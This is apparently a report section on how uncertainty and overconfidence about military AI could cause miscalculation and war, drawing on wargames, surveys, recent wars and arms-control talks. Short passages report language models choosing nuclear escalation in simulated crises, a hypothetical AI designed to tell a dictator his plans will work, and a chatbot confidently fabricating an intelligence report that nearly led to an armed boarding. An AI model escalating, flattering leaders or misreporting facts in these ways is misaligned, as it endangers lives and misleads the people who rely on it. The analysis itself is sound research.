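### A cyberweapon against nuclear command

A much larger wargame varied what players knew about their own strengths and weaknesses. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used it to study attacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders control nuclear forces. The 580 players, about 71% of them American, ranged from students to a former head of state. They played in 115 teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear power called Our State, in a crisis with an equally strong neighbour, Other State.

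In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region of Our State and announced that it now ruled the region. In the second, it invaded Our State and prepared its nuclear forces, and players learned that it was considering using them first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, but no opponent replied and no referee decided how the plan turned out.

Schneider and colleagues randomly gave some teams a cyber exploit, a way to break into Other State's NC3 and stop it from launching nuclear weapons. The briefing said the exploit had "a high probability of success", but that nobody knew how long its effects would last or how long it would remain available. Some teams learned that they had a vulnerability, meaning that Other State had a similar exploit against them, which the briefing described in nearly identical words. Other teams had both the exploit and the vulnerability,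 or neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used the exploit in the second scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams with the exploit did. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 28 teams, so roughly six teams with the exploit alone and three with both the exploit and the vulnerability used nuclear weapons. If the exploit had no effect, all nine would be exploit teams only about once in 700 games. But a split at least as uneven as six to three would often occur by chance, so the game gives little reason to think that a vulnerability made exploit teams more careful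 about nuclear use.

The game gave little support to many strategists' fear that a state with vulnerable nuclear command, control and communications would strike first, before it lost the ability to strike. No team's plan linked nuclear use to worry about the team's own vulnerability. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. One cited doubts about whether "our nuclear deterrence was real".

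However, some vulnerable teams tried to ensure that their weapons would still launch. They gave lower-level commanders launch authority in advance (predelegation) or planned to automate the launch. One team, which had both an exploit and a vulnerability, ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on its NC3. Under that order, commanders who mistook an ordinary computer fault for a cyberattack might have started a nuclear war.

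The exploit also encouraged attacks by other means. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned counterforce attacks, meaning attacks on the enemy's nuclear weapons or its ability to launch them. Twenty would have used only the cyber exploit, 19 would have combined it with attacks such as air strikes or special forces raids, and four would have attacked without a cyber exploit. The exploit seems to have persuaded teams that a much larger operation could succeed.

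Having a vulnerability discouraged teams from using their own exploit while the crisis was mild. In the first scenario, 45% of teams with only an exploit used it, while teams that also had a vulnerability did so about half as often. This caution disappeared in the second scenario, when 92% of the teams with both used their exploit, some because they feared that Other State was about to launch.

### Were the players overconfident?

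Schneider and colleagues attribute the more aggressive plans to overconfidence, though in places they more cautiously call it "perhaps-misplaced certainty". "Overconfidence" is a questionable term because the briefing told players that the exploit would probably work, and they had little reason to disbelieve it.

Suppose a team takes "a high probability of success" to mean 80%, and thinks Other State is 30% likely to launch nuclear weapons if left alone. If the team uses the exploit and attacks, it expects Other State to be able to retaliate only 20% of the time. Even if Other State always retaliates when it can, attacking looks safer than waiting, and the team hasn't overestimated anything in its briefing. But if the exploit works only half the time, the same plan raises the risk of a nuclear launch from 30% to 50%. The game had no true success rate for the exploit, so it can't show whether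 the team was overconfident.

*Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) defines overconfidence as confidence that exceeds the true likelihood of an outcome. The paper points out that researchers can't establish overconfidence in a hypothetical crisis, because nobody knows whether a policy would have worked. By this standard, the NC3 game shows that confidence in a secret advantage made players more aggressive, but not that they were overconfident.

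Teams that had no exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. The briefing told them that they had no access to Other State's NC3, yet a little over 30% of them included a cyberattack on it in their second plan, and many made it the centre of their strategy. Some vulnerable teams also planned to patch the flaw in their own NC3, though the briefing said it was unclear how to do so. These players seem to have believed that such actions were possible because they needed them to be.

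Schneider and colleagues also note that players trusted their exploit and played down their vulnerability, even though the briefing described both in the same terms. This is less convincing as evidence of bias, because many vulnerable players held back, thinking the enemy's cyberattack would work. Someone who consistently expected such attacks to work would be bolder with an exploit and more cautious with a vulnerability, which is roughly how players behaved.

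### How far the results apply to AI

The exploit resembles military AI in that it was hidden, it had never been used against the enemy, and its owner couldn't be sure what it would do. The results apply most directly to AI that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks. If such AI made exploits against NC3 more common, more governments could face the choice these teams faced.

The comparison is weaker for other kinds of military AI. Teams had a reason to use the exploit quickly because it could stop working at any moment, while software that recognises ships might keep its advantage for months. Many players also chose the exploit because it was covert and seemed less likely to escalate the crisis, reasons that wouldn't apply to drones that sink a fleet.

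The exploit was also unusually powerful, because Schneider and colleagues deliberately simulated a worst case. They note that a single cyberattack could hardly do so much unless a country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system was highly centralised and had few backups. The closest AI equivalent might be software that seemed able to find all of a rival's mobile missile launchers.

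### Officials who were too sure

Surveys can ask officials about facts that researchers can check, whereas nobody knows the right answers in an invented crisis. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officials at military colleges in Canada, Norway and the United States and at the NATO Defense College between 2015 and 2023. About three-quarters of the officials were serving military personnel, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies.

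Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A few were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Even when officials claimed complete certainty, by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The pattern was much the same for soldiers and civilians, and for Americans and non-Americans. It also appeared when officials answered in words. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

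Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability an official gave a statement and its actual truth value, which is 1 if true and 0 if false. Lower scores are better. An official who gives a statement a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false, while an answer of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% would have done better by answering 50% every time. The statements officials rated as more likely were true more often, so they had some relevant knowledge, but their overconfidence raised their scores by more than that knowledge lowered them.

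Errors like these could change a decision about war. By the earlier reasoning about deterrence, if failure would hurt B one and a half times as much as success would help it, B should attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. B would attack on the advice of an official who put the chance at 90%, but that would be a mistake if such advice is right only 57% of the time.

Friedman also found that officials tend to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they are considering is true. In one experiment, half the officials estimated the chances that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010. The other half estimated the chances that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such pairs of questions, they added up to 110% on average.

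A bias of this size would produce mutual optimism even if neither side had any secrets. If A's officials estimated A's chance of winning a war and B's officials estimated B's, the two estimates would add up to 110%. The two states could still settle if war would cause each of them losses worth 10% of the prize. If drones cut those losses to 3%, the bias alone would prevent a deal.

The survey measured quick intuitions, because the officials had no staff, no intelligence reports and little reason to spend long on each answer. Canadian intelligence forecasts, by contrast, were underconfident, so careful analysis and review may remove much of the overconfidence. But leaders don't always rely on it. Friedman cites the George W. Bush administration, which did little systematic work on the long-term risks of invading Iraq and relied on the intuition that the United States could easily stabilise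 the country.

The choice of statements also affects the results. If researchers pick facts because they are surprising, sensible people will get many of them wrong and look overconfident. This is less of a problem for the paired-question experiment, because half the officials saw each version. Friedman's findings also held across a wide range of subjects. But none of the main tests included a question about how well a new weapon would perform.

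### Two minutes of training

Before the survey, Friedman gave some officials, chosen at random, a short note saying that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better by giving less certain answers. Officials spent about two minutes reading it. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't see it.

Almost all of the improvement came from officials giving answers closer to 50%. The average distance from 50% fell from 28 percentage points to 23, so a typical answer of 78% became 73%. The trained officials still did worse on average than someone who answered 50% to every question.

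It isn't clear how long the effect lasts, because each official took only one survey. The same warning could do harm in an office whose analysts are already too cautious, as the Canadian ones were. Before giving the warning, an office would need to score its past judgments to find out which way it errs.

### From confidence to attack

Friedman measured whether officials were overconfident, but not whether overconfidence made them more willing to fight. Experiments by the political scientist Dominic Johnson and others address that question. In one, a wargame published in 2006, people at linked computers played political leaders in a dispute. According to a later article by Johnson and colleagues, men, but not women, overestimated their chances of success, and more overconfident players were more likely to attack.

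Players of a competitive game may attack because they want to win, not because they think it is the right policy. For their 2012 article, Johnson and colleagues therefore asked 130 men, mostly students at a Californian university, to respond as US president to three invented crises: a hijacking, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan and a possible coup in Latin America. In each, they could make concessions, negotiate or use force. They also rated how likely their choice was to succeed, from 0 to 10. Men who were more confident in their choices tended to choose more aggressive policies, as did those who were more politically conservative.

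This result is harder to interpret than the 2006 result. The men rated the policy they had chosen, so choosing to attack may have made them confident, or force may have seemed more likely to work. The researchers also couldn't tell whether anyone's confidence was excessive. The participants in the second experiment were mostly young men with no government experience, although Friedman's results suggest that officials share the underlying bias.

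These studies also use "overconfidence" in different senses. Johnson uses it to mean expecting too much success, while Friedman uses it to mean being too certain of any statement, including a pessimistic one. British officials who were sure in 1938 that German bombing would kill hundreds of thousands were overconfident in Friedman's sense, but their certainty made them more willing to make concessions. Whether false certainty about AI leads to war therefore depends on what leaders are certain of.

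### Overconfidence in AI

Schneider, in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, argues that leaders are likely to be overconfident about AI in particular. She thinks people overestimate a new technology most when they face a problem with no good solution, or when the technology supports something they already wanted to do. She writes that players in the NC3 game "wished away the uncertainty" about the exploit because they saw no other way out of the crisis.

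Her argument also relies on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate their ability. In the NC3 game, players with limited nuclear expertise were more likely to use the exploit and to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. The same tendency could affect new leaders with little military experience and young soldiers who use AI. AI systems may make it worse, because many present their answers with more certainty than they should.

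Schneider suggests that dictators may be especially at risk. A ruler who distrusts his generals might prefer AI that he considers loyal, and a system designed to please him could predict that his plans will work. This is plausible, since Russian officials were reportedly afraid to challenge President Putin's assumptions about Ukraine. But she offers no case in which a ruler has used AI this way.

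Much of the evidence for Schneider's argument is indirect. The NC3 game concerned a cyberweapon, and the AI experiments she mentions studied young teachers and inexperienced investors. Officers may also trust AI too little, as Union generals did with the newer rifles in the American Civil War. Schneider acknowledges that a force that distrusts all of its AI's output may be unable to respond.

Experience alone might not solve the problem, because organisations also have reasons to be optimistic. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) describes how the American armed services compete with one another and how programme managers exaggerate a technology's capabilities to win funding. The military's "can-do" culture adds to the optimism, as do ordinary biases such as underestimating how long a project will take. Lin sees similar patterns in how defence entrepreneurs present AI.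 Even an experienced leader who understands AI well could therefore receive inflated reports about it.

### Wargames played by language models

Some researchers now run wargames in which AI models make all the decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. By comparison, 9% of the human teams in the second NC3 scenario used nuclear weapons, though the two wargames differed in many other ways.

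Panda and Reddie argue that such games provide data about language models, not about the people who would control a nuclear crisis. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Officials often discuss the limits of those threats in private, and models can't learn from those discussions. Payne cites an earlier study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

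The models' behaviour also depends heavily on the rules. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a few games between two nuclear states with a border dispute. The models avoided war until the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and then the models used nuclear weapons. This game also let models write their own moves, while Payne's gave them a menu, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Running one model a thousand times wouldn't make it a better stand-in for a president, because each run would repeat the same biases.

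These games could still help governments that use models as advisers, because a president who knew that a model tended to recommend escalation could take that into account. But the games can't show whether human leaders would fight because they misjudged a rival's AI.

### Is ignorance or false certainty more dangerous?

Uncertainty had different effects in the two human wargames. In the CSIS game, players who didn't know what Purple's AI could do struck harder once Purple had attacked them. In the NC3 game, players who doubted that their own nuclear weapons would launch became more cautious. One explanation is that the CSIS players could reduce the threat by destroying Purple's weapons, while a team that doubted its own nuclear forces could rely on them less if an attack went wrong. Uncertainty about a rival's strength may therefore encourage attacks in a war that has already begun, while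 uncertainty about one's own strength may discourage them.

The effects of confidence were more consistent, and they suggest that confidence in one's own advantage is more dangerous than ignorance. Teams with an exploit made more aggressive plans, and the more confident participants in both of Johnson's experiments chose more aggressive policies. Schub's study of Cold War documents also found that certainty could make war more likely when officials lacked the information to justify it.

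Most of these experiments, however, show that confident people are more aggressive without showing whether their confidence is mistaken. Only the 2006 experiment measured both whether players overestimated their chances and whether they attacked. A government that is rightly confident in its AI may also threaten its rival or start a war, but that wouldn't be a miscalculation.

Uncertainty can also lead to false confidence. Some teams with no exploit assumed they could still attack the enemy's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and some teams that doubted their own vulnerable command systems came to trust automatic launch instead. A government unsure about its AI at the start of a crisis might become overconfident in the same way, especially if it has no good alternatives.

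A better experiment would vary what players believe about a weapon while keeping its actual performance the same. Researchers could give every team AI-guided drones that work half the time, but tell some teams that the success rate is 50%, tell others it is 90%, and give the rest no figure. Teams would negotiate before fighting, and dice would decide whether the drones worked. If the teams told 90% fought most often, the main danger would be false certainty, whereas if the teams given no figure did, it would be ignorance. Researchers could also ask the teams given no figure to estimate the success rate before and during the crisis, to see whether they became more certain as it went on.

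## What recent wars have revealed about military AI

In a war, unlike a wargame, weapons face an enemy who is really trying to defeat them, and governments far from the fighting can watch. Satellite companies sell pictures of the damage, soldiers post videos of strikes, and both armies collect wreckage. Outsiders can often use this evidence to work out what a weapon hit. It is much harder to tell how many shots missed or how much the software contributed to the hits, and the armies that know have reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet.

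### Ukraine: hit rates and countermeasures

Human pilots have steered most small attack drones in Ukraine by video link, which jamming often cuts just before impact. Both sides have therefore fitted some drones with software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the final approach by itself. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten.

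These figures are estimates, not results from a controlled comparison, and the size of the gain depends on the starting point. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI found in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. The remaining 20 to 40% is about twice Bondar's starting figure, so the software may have multiplied hits by two or three instead of five. Even with that failure rate, Watling and Reynolds credited such drones with 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

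Hit rates can also fall quickly. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a GPS-guided American artillery shell, hit its targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% six weeks later, after Russian jammers had adapted. A foreign analyst who relied on the early results would have overestimated the shell's later hit rate more than tenfold.

Excalibur doesn't use AI, and software that steers by camera should be harder to jam. But smoke, nets and decoys can still defeat it. Both armies also avoid jamming without AI, by flying drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable. A foreign analyst watching a video of a drone hitting a tank under heavy jamming might conclude that AI guided the drone when it was controlled through a cable.

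Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025 shows how far claims can differ from the evidence. Ukraine launched drones from trucks hidden deep inside Russia and said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of those. Videos and satellite images confirm that the raid did serious damage. Ukraine's security service also said that drones used AI to continue along a planned route when they lost their signal, but outsiders could not tell from the burnt aircraft how many drones did so, if any.

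Of the recent wars, the one in Ukraine provides the best evidence about AI against a capable enemy, because Russia has many jammers and changes its methods often. But the evidence is mostly about short flights over land. In the Taiwan Strait, drones would have to find moving ships from tens of kilometres away, and a rival could not learn how well they would do that from strikes on tanks in Donetsk.

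### India and Pakistan: a missile with a longer reach than expected

India and Pakistan disagree about how many aircraft each lost when they fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Pakistan used Chinese J-10C fighters armed with Chinese PL-15 missiles, and said it had shot down six Indian jets. India's chief of defence staff admitted to some losses but rejected that figure. American officials told Reuters that a J-10 had shot down at least two Indian aircraft. In August, India's air force chief claimed that India had destroyed five Pakistani fighters and a larger aircraft, which Pakistan denied.

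Reuters later reported a misjudgment of the kind that bargaining theory is concerned with. In *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* (2025), Indian and Pakistani officials said that Indian pilots thought they were safe because they believed the missile's range was about 150 kilometres, the widely quoted figure for the export version. According to the Pakistani officials, the missile that hit a French-made Rafale came from about 200 kilometres away. India misjudged the missile's range, which is a simpler quantity than the skill of its software.

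The four-day war between India and Pakistan produced little evidence about military AI. The Indian government credited Akashteer, an automated air-defence network, with stopping every incoming projectile, though Indian military briefers had acknowledged limited damage at four air bases. Chinese equipment had a mixed record. Pakistan's J-10C fighters did well, but its Chinese-made air-defence missiles did not stop India from hitting several air bases, as satellite images showed. An observer could use the same war to argue that Chinese weapons are excellent or that they are poor.

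Some of the evidence was fake. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote in its 2025 report that China used the fighting to advertise its weapons and that fake social media accounts spread AI-generated pictures of supposed Rafale wreckage to hurt French sales.

The fighting shows that the PL-15 can hit a modern jet whose pilots underestimate the missile's range. Pilots who know about the longer range can stay further away, so the missile may be less effective next time. The export version also doesn't show how far China's own version can fly.

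### Iran: what the Maven figures measure

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds, and more than twice the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Other accounts say that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets that day. The two claims differ because commanders may not strike every target on a list.

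The Pentagon reported 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day, so the opening day was exceptional. Commanders had weeks to prepare for it. The comparison with 2003 also mixes the effect of AI with two decades of improvement in weapons and sensors.

Iran was also a much easier opponent than the one for which the Pentagon built Maven. The journalist Katrina Manson said in a Carnegie Endowment interview that the Pentagon launched the project in 2017 because it feared a war with China, in which American forces might not control the air and satellites might come under attack. Strikes in 2025 had already damaged Iran's air defences, and Iran could not disrupt American satellites and data links the way China might. The war showed that Maven can handle a huge number of targets when data flows freely, but it provided little evidence about how the system performs when an enemy jams the links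 or floods the sensors with decoys.

China watched this war closely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the Chinese firm Jing'an said it had tracked more than 100 American warships and dozens of aircraft in the weeks before the war by cross-checking ship and flight data. American officials doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications. Even if the firm's claim is true, knowing where the ships and aircraft were would not show how well their software worked.

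Even if a rival managed to study the software, the version it studied would soon be out of date. The Pentagon plans to drop Anthropic's models, and it integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, an official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. It reportedly killed at least 175 people, including about 120 children, according to a letter from 25 senators that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published in July.

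The letter summarises press reports about the military's investigation. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site, once a naval facility, seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Analysts reviewed the site several more times, but nobody updated the database. Before the strike, the system also displayed warnings that the intelligence was old, which staff reportedly ignored for the sake of "expediency".

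The letter doesn't mention AI, and every failure it describes could have happened without AI. But in September, three senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated data in the strike, and asked inspectors general to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). In November 2026, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

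AI could have contributed in at least two ways. The software may have used the old entry to rank the site as a target. Or it may have produced targets so quickly that people had no time to check them, even if it played no part in choosing this site. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, or seven analysts working for 24 hours straight. The book *Project Maven*, which Kane and Chaudhry cite, says the programme has since reached 5,000 targets in a day, which would require 35 analysts.

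People who can do this work seem to be scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, according to The Decoder. He said he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

The 13,000 strikes include at least one terrible error, and outsiders don't know how many others. A rival that judged Maven by its pace would overrate it if such errors were common. The rival might also notice that a change to a building can take more than six years to reach the targeting database, and hide a headquarters in a building that the database still lists as something else.

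### The Chinese ship

AI can also mislead a government about what another country is doing. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a case from the war with Iran that spring. An intelligence report produced using AI falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), CNN spoke to four people familiar with the episode, two of whom said that armed personnel were getting ready to board.

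The mistake began when a Special Operations Command analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Its familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence that had been checked.

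Before the boarding, officials went back to the underlying intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. Reading the report more carefully might not have revealed the error, because a well-written report looks the same whether it interprets the intelligence correctly or not.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command gave no immediate comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The account therefore depends on anonymous sources. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

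One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which may be too strong. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. However, an armed boarding at sea during a war would have been more dangerous than an inspection in port, particularly if the crew had resisted. The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake long before they had chatbots.

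AI may make such mistakes more frequent because it makes searching for rare things easier. Suppose software reads the manifests of 10,000 ships, one of which is carrying nuclear parts. If it always recognises the parts but wrongly reports them on one innocent ship in 1,000, it raises about 11 alarms, ten of them false, even though it is right about 99.9% of the ships. Human analysts with the same error rates would also raise mostly false alarms, but they would take much longer to read 10,000 manifests.

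Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark, HalluLens, on which leading models gave false answers to 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, and answering questions from memory is a different task from reading a manifest. But the range suggests that an analyst can't assume a model that did well on one task will do well on another.

China couldn't easily have corrected the mistake. It presumably knew what the ship was carrying, but its denial would have proved as little as a state's claim that its drones work. Inspecting the cargo would settle the matter, which is one reason a government might agree to an inspection it resents, as China did in 1993.

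CNN reported that the military has no single standard for verifying what AI produces, and that different organisations use different systems and safety procedures. Whether someone catches the next false report may therefore depend on which command it comes from. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

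### What a victory over a weaker enemy proves

Suppose country B watches country A's drones sink the fleet of a much weaker state. Beforehand, B thought there was a 35% chance that the drones could beat B's jammers, which are better than the weaker state's. Drones that good would win the war against the weaker state 95% of the time, but drones that couldn't beat B's jammers would still win it 80% of the time. After A's victory, B should raise its estimate only to 39%. In the earlier deterrence example, B held back only at 40% or more, so it would still attack. If A had lost, B should have cut its estimate to about 12%. Observers therefore learn much more when an AI-enabled force struggles against a weak enemy than when it wins.

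A's own government should reason the same way, but may find that difficult after a victory. French generals had a similar problem after their new rifle beat Garibaldi's volunteers in 1867. American commanders who watched Maven handle 1,000 targets in a day might expect too much of it against China, especially if nobody tells them about its errors.

A war can also make the uncertainty more unequal. A knows how many drones it launched, how many lost their way and which software version each carried. B mainly sees the videos A chooses to release. If A learns from its records that the drones are better than B thinks, it has gained private information from the war, which makes a later war between A and B more likely in the bargaining model.

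Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) that smaller wars are likely to speed up military competition in AI, because they demonstrate new capabilities and help them spread. They describe China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as already exchanging knowledge. In their view, whether this makes a war between great powers more likely depends partly on whether the new technologies favour attack or defence.

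Some of what spreads is practical skill that outsiders can't learn from videos. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, and people linked to cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones. But Kempkey and colleagues note that the growth in attacks began before those reports, and that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread so far.

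A state that watches a war without fighting in it learns more about other armies than about its own. China could study how Maven performed over Iran in the spring of 2026 and how well Ukrainian drones worked against Russian jamming, and still not know whether its own crews would trust their software under fire.

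## Ways to reduce uncertainty between rivals

Two governments that disagree about who would win a war could in principle find out by inspecting each other's forces, but they almost never do. Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists, argued in 2020 that the main obstacle to arms control is the inspection it requires. Each state has to see enough of its rival's forces to know that the rival is keeping to the deal, but an inspector who sees that much may also learn how to defeat those forces. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War.

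### Inspections that show too little or too much

Suppose country B offers country A a concession worth a tenth of the disputed island if A agrees not to install a new version of its drone software. If A cheats, it keeps both the concession and the software unless B notices, in which case it loses both. B could inspect in three ways, and would also learn something about A's drones from each.

| Inspection | Chance that B notices cheating | Fall in A's chance of winning a war |
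| --- | --- | --- |
| Count the chips in A's data centres | 20% | 0.01 |
| Have a neutral laboratory test the drones | 60% | 0.05 |
| Read the software | 95% | 0.20 |

If the new software would raise A's chance of winning by 0.1, A keeps its promise as long as B would notice cheating at least half the time. The laboratory test is good enough for that, and A comes out ahead because it gains 0.1 from the concession and loses only 0.05 from the test. If the software would raise A's chance by 0.3, cheating is more tempting, and B would have to notice it at least 75% of the time. Only reading the software would achieve that, but A would lose twice as much from it as the concession is worth, so the deal fails when the software matters most.

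Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added in 2023 that some technologies make this problem much worse than others. Agreements are hardest when civilians use a technology widely and armed forces have also built it into much of what they do. Long-range rockets have only a few uses, so inspectors can check them without seeing much else. Ships have many uses, so an inspector who visits a shipyard to count battleships also sees the other vessels there.

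Compliance with limits on military AI looks hard to verify. Banks and armies can train their models on the same chips, so an inspector has to look closely at what the software does. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No similar measurement exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

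Militaries also have strong reason to refuse close inspection. An inspector who wanted to know what Maven can do, for example, would have to see the satellite images and classified reports it combines.

According to an article in War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted that the other could destroy it. A state that hopes for a lasting monopoly on advanced AI may have no such reason to hold back.

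The problem is worse for some military uses of AI than for others. States can easily promise not to build software with the authority to launch nuclear weapons, because it has no civilian purpose and a ban would cost businesses nothing. But they can hardly check one another's promises, because no government is likely to let a rival's inspectors into its nuclear command system.

### What the United States and China have agreed

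In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers the decision, but not the software that might warn a president of an attack or recommend a response.

The United States and China resumed talks in 2026. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May to discuss AI safety, and the first dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington for a summit that produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but the two governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and talk again in November. They also plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set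 up a new AI safety* (2026).

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, observes that these arrangements do not limit anyone's AI and include no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan treats them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. In a 2021 position paper, China listed "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" among the risks of military AI.

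Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

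Bessent has described the Shenzhen agreement as a promise that humans will take part in any military decision that AI makes, but also as a promise that no major operation will start without a human being involved. If A's president orders 600 drones into the air and the drones then choose their own targets, A has kept the second promise and arguably broken the first. Even the first promise might change little, since a human supposedly approved each of the roughly 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran. A rival can learn almost nothing from the pledge about how an AI-enabled force would fight.

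### What each measure would reveal and cost

| Measure | What the rival would learn | What it would cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talks about doctrine and human control | How the other side says it would use AI | Some clues about its fears and weaknesses |
| Notice of tests and exercises | That a troop movement probably isn't an attack | Some surprise, and a chance for the rival to watch |
| Crisis hotline | The other side's account of an event | Little, though either side can use it to lie |
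| Incident reporting | That a system failed, and perhaps how | The rival may exploit the fault |
| Outside evaluation | How a system performs in agreed conditions | The evaluator gets access to the system |
| Monitoring of computing hardware | How much AI a country could train | The locations of targets for sabotage |

A military risks little by adopting the measures at the top of the table, mainly because they concern intent, accidents and procedures. It has more to lose from those at the bottom, which reveal more about its strength.

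Talks between the United States and China offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, according to former American officials who spoke to Chow for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). That is a good reason for Americans to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to be careful about what they say. Unofficial talks may allow more candour. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) reports that a group of American and Chinese experts has discussed AI and national security for seven years.

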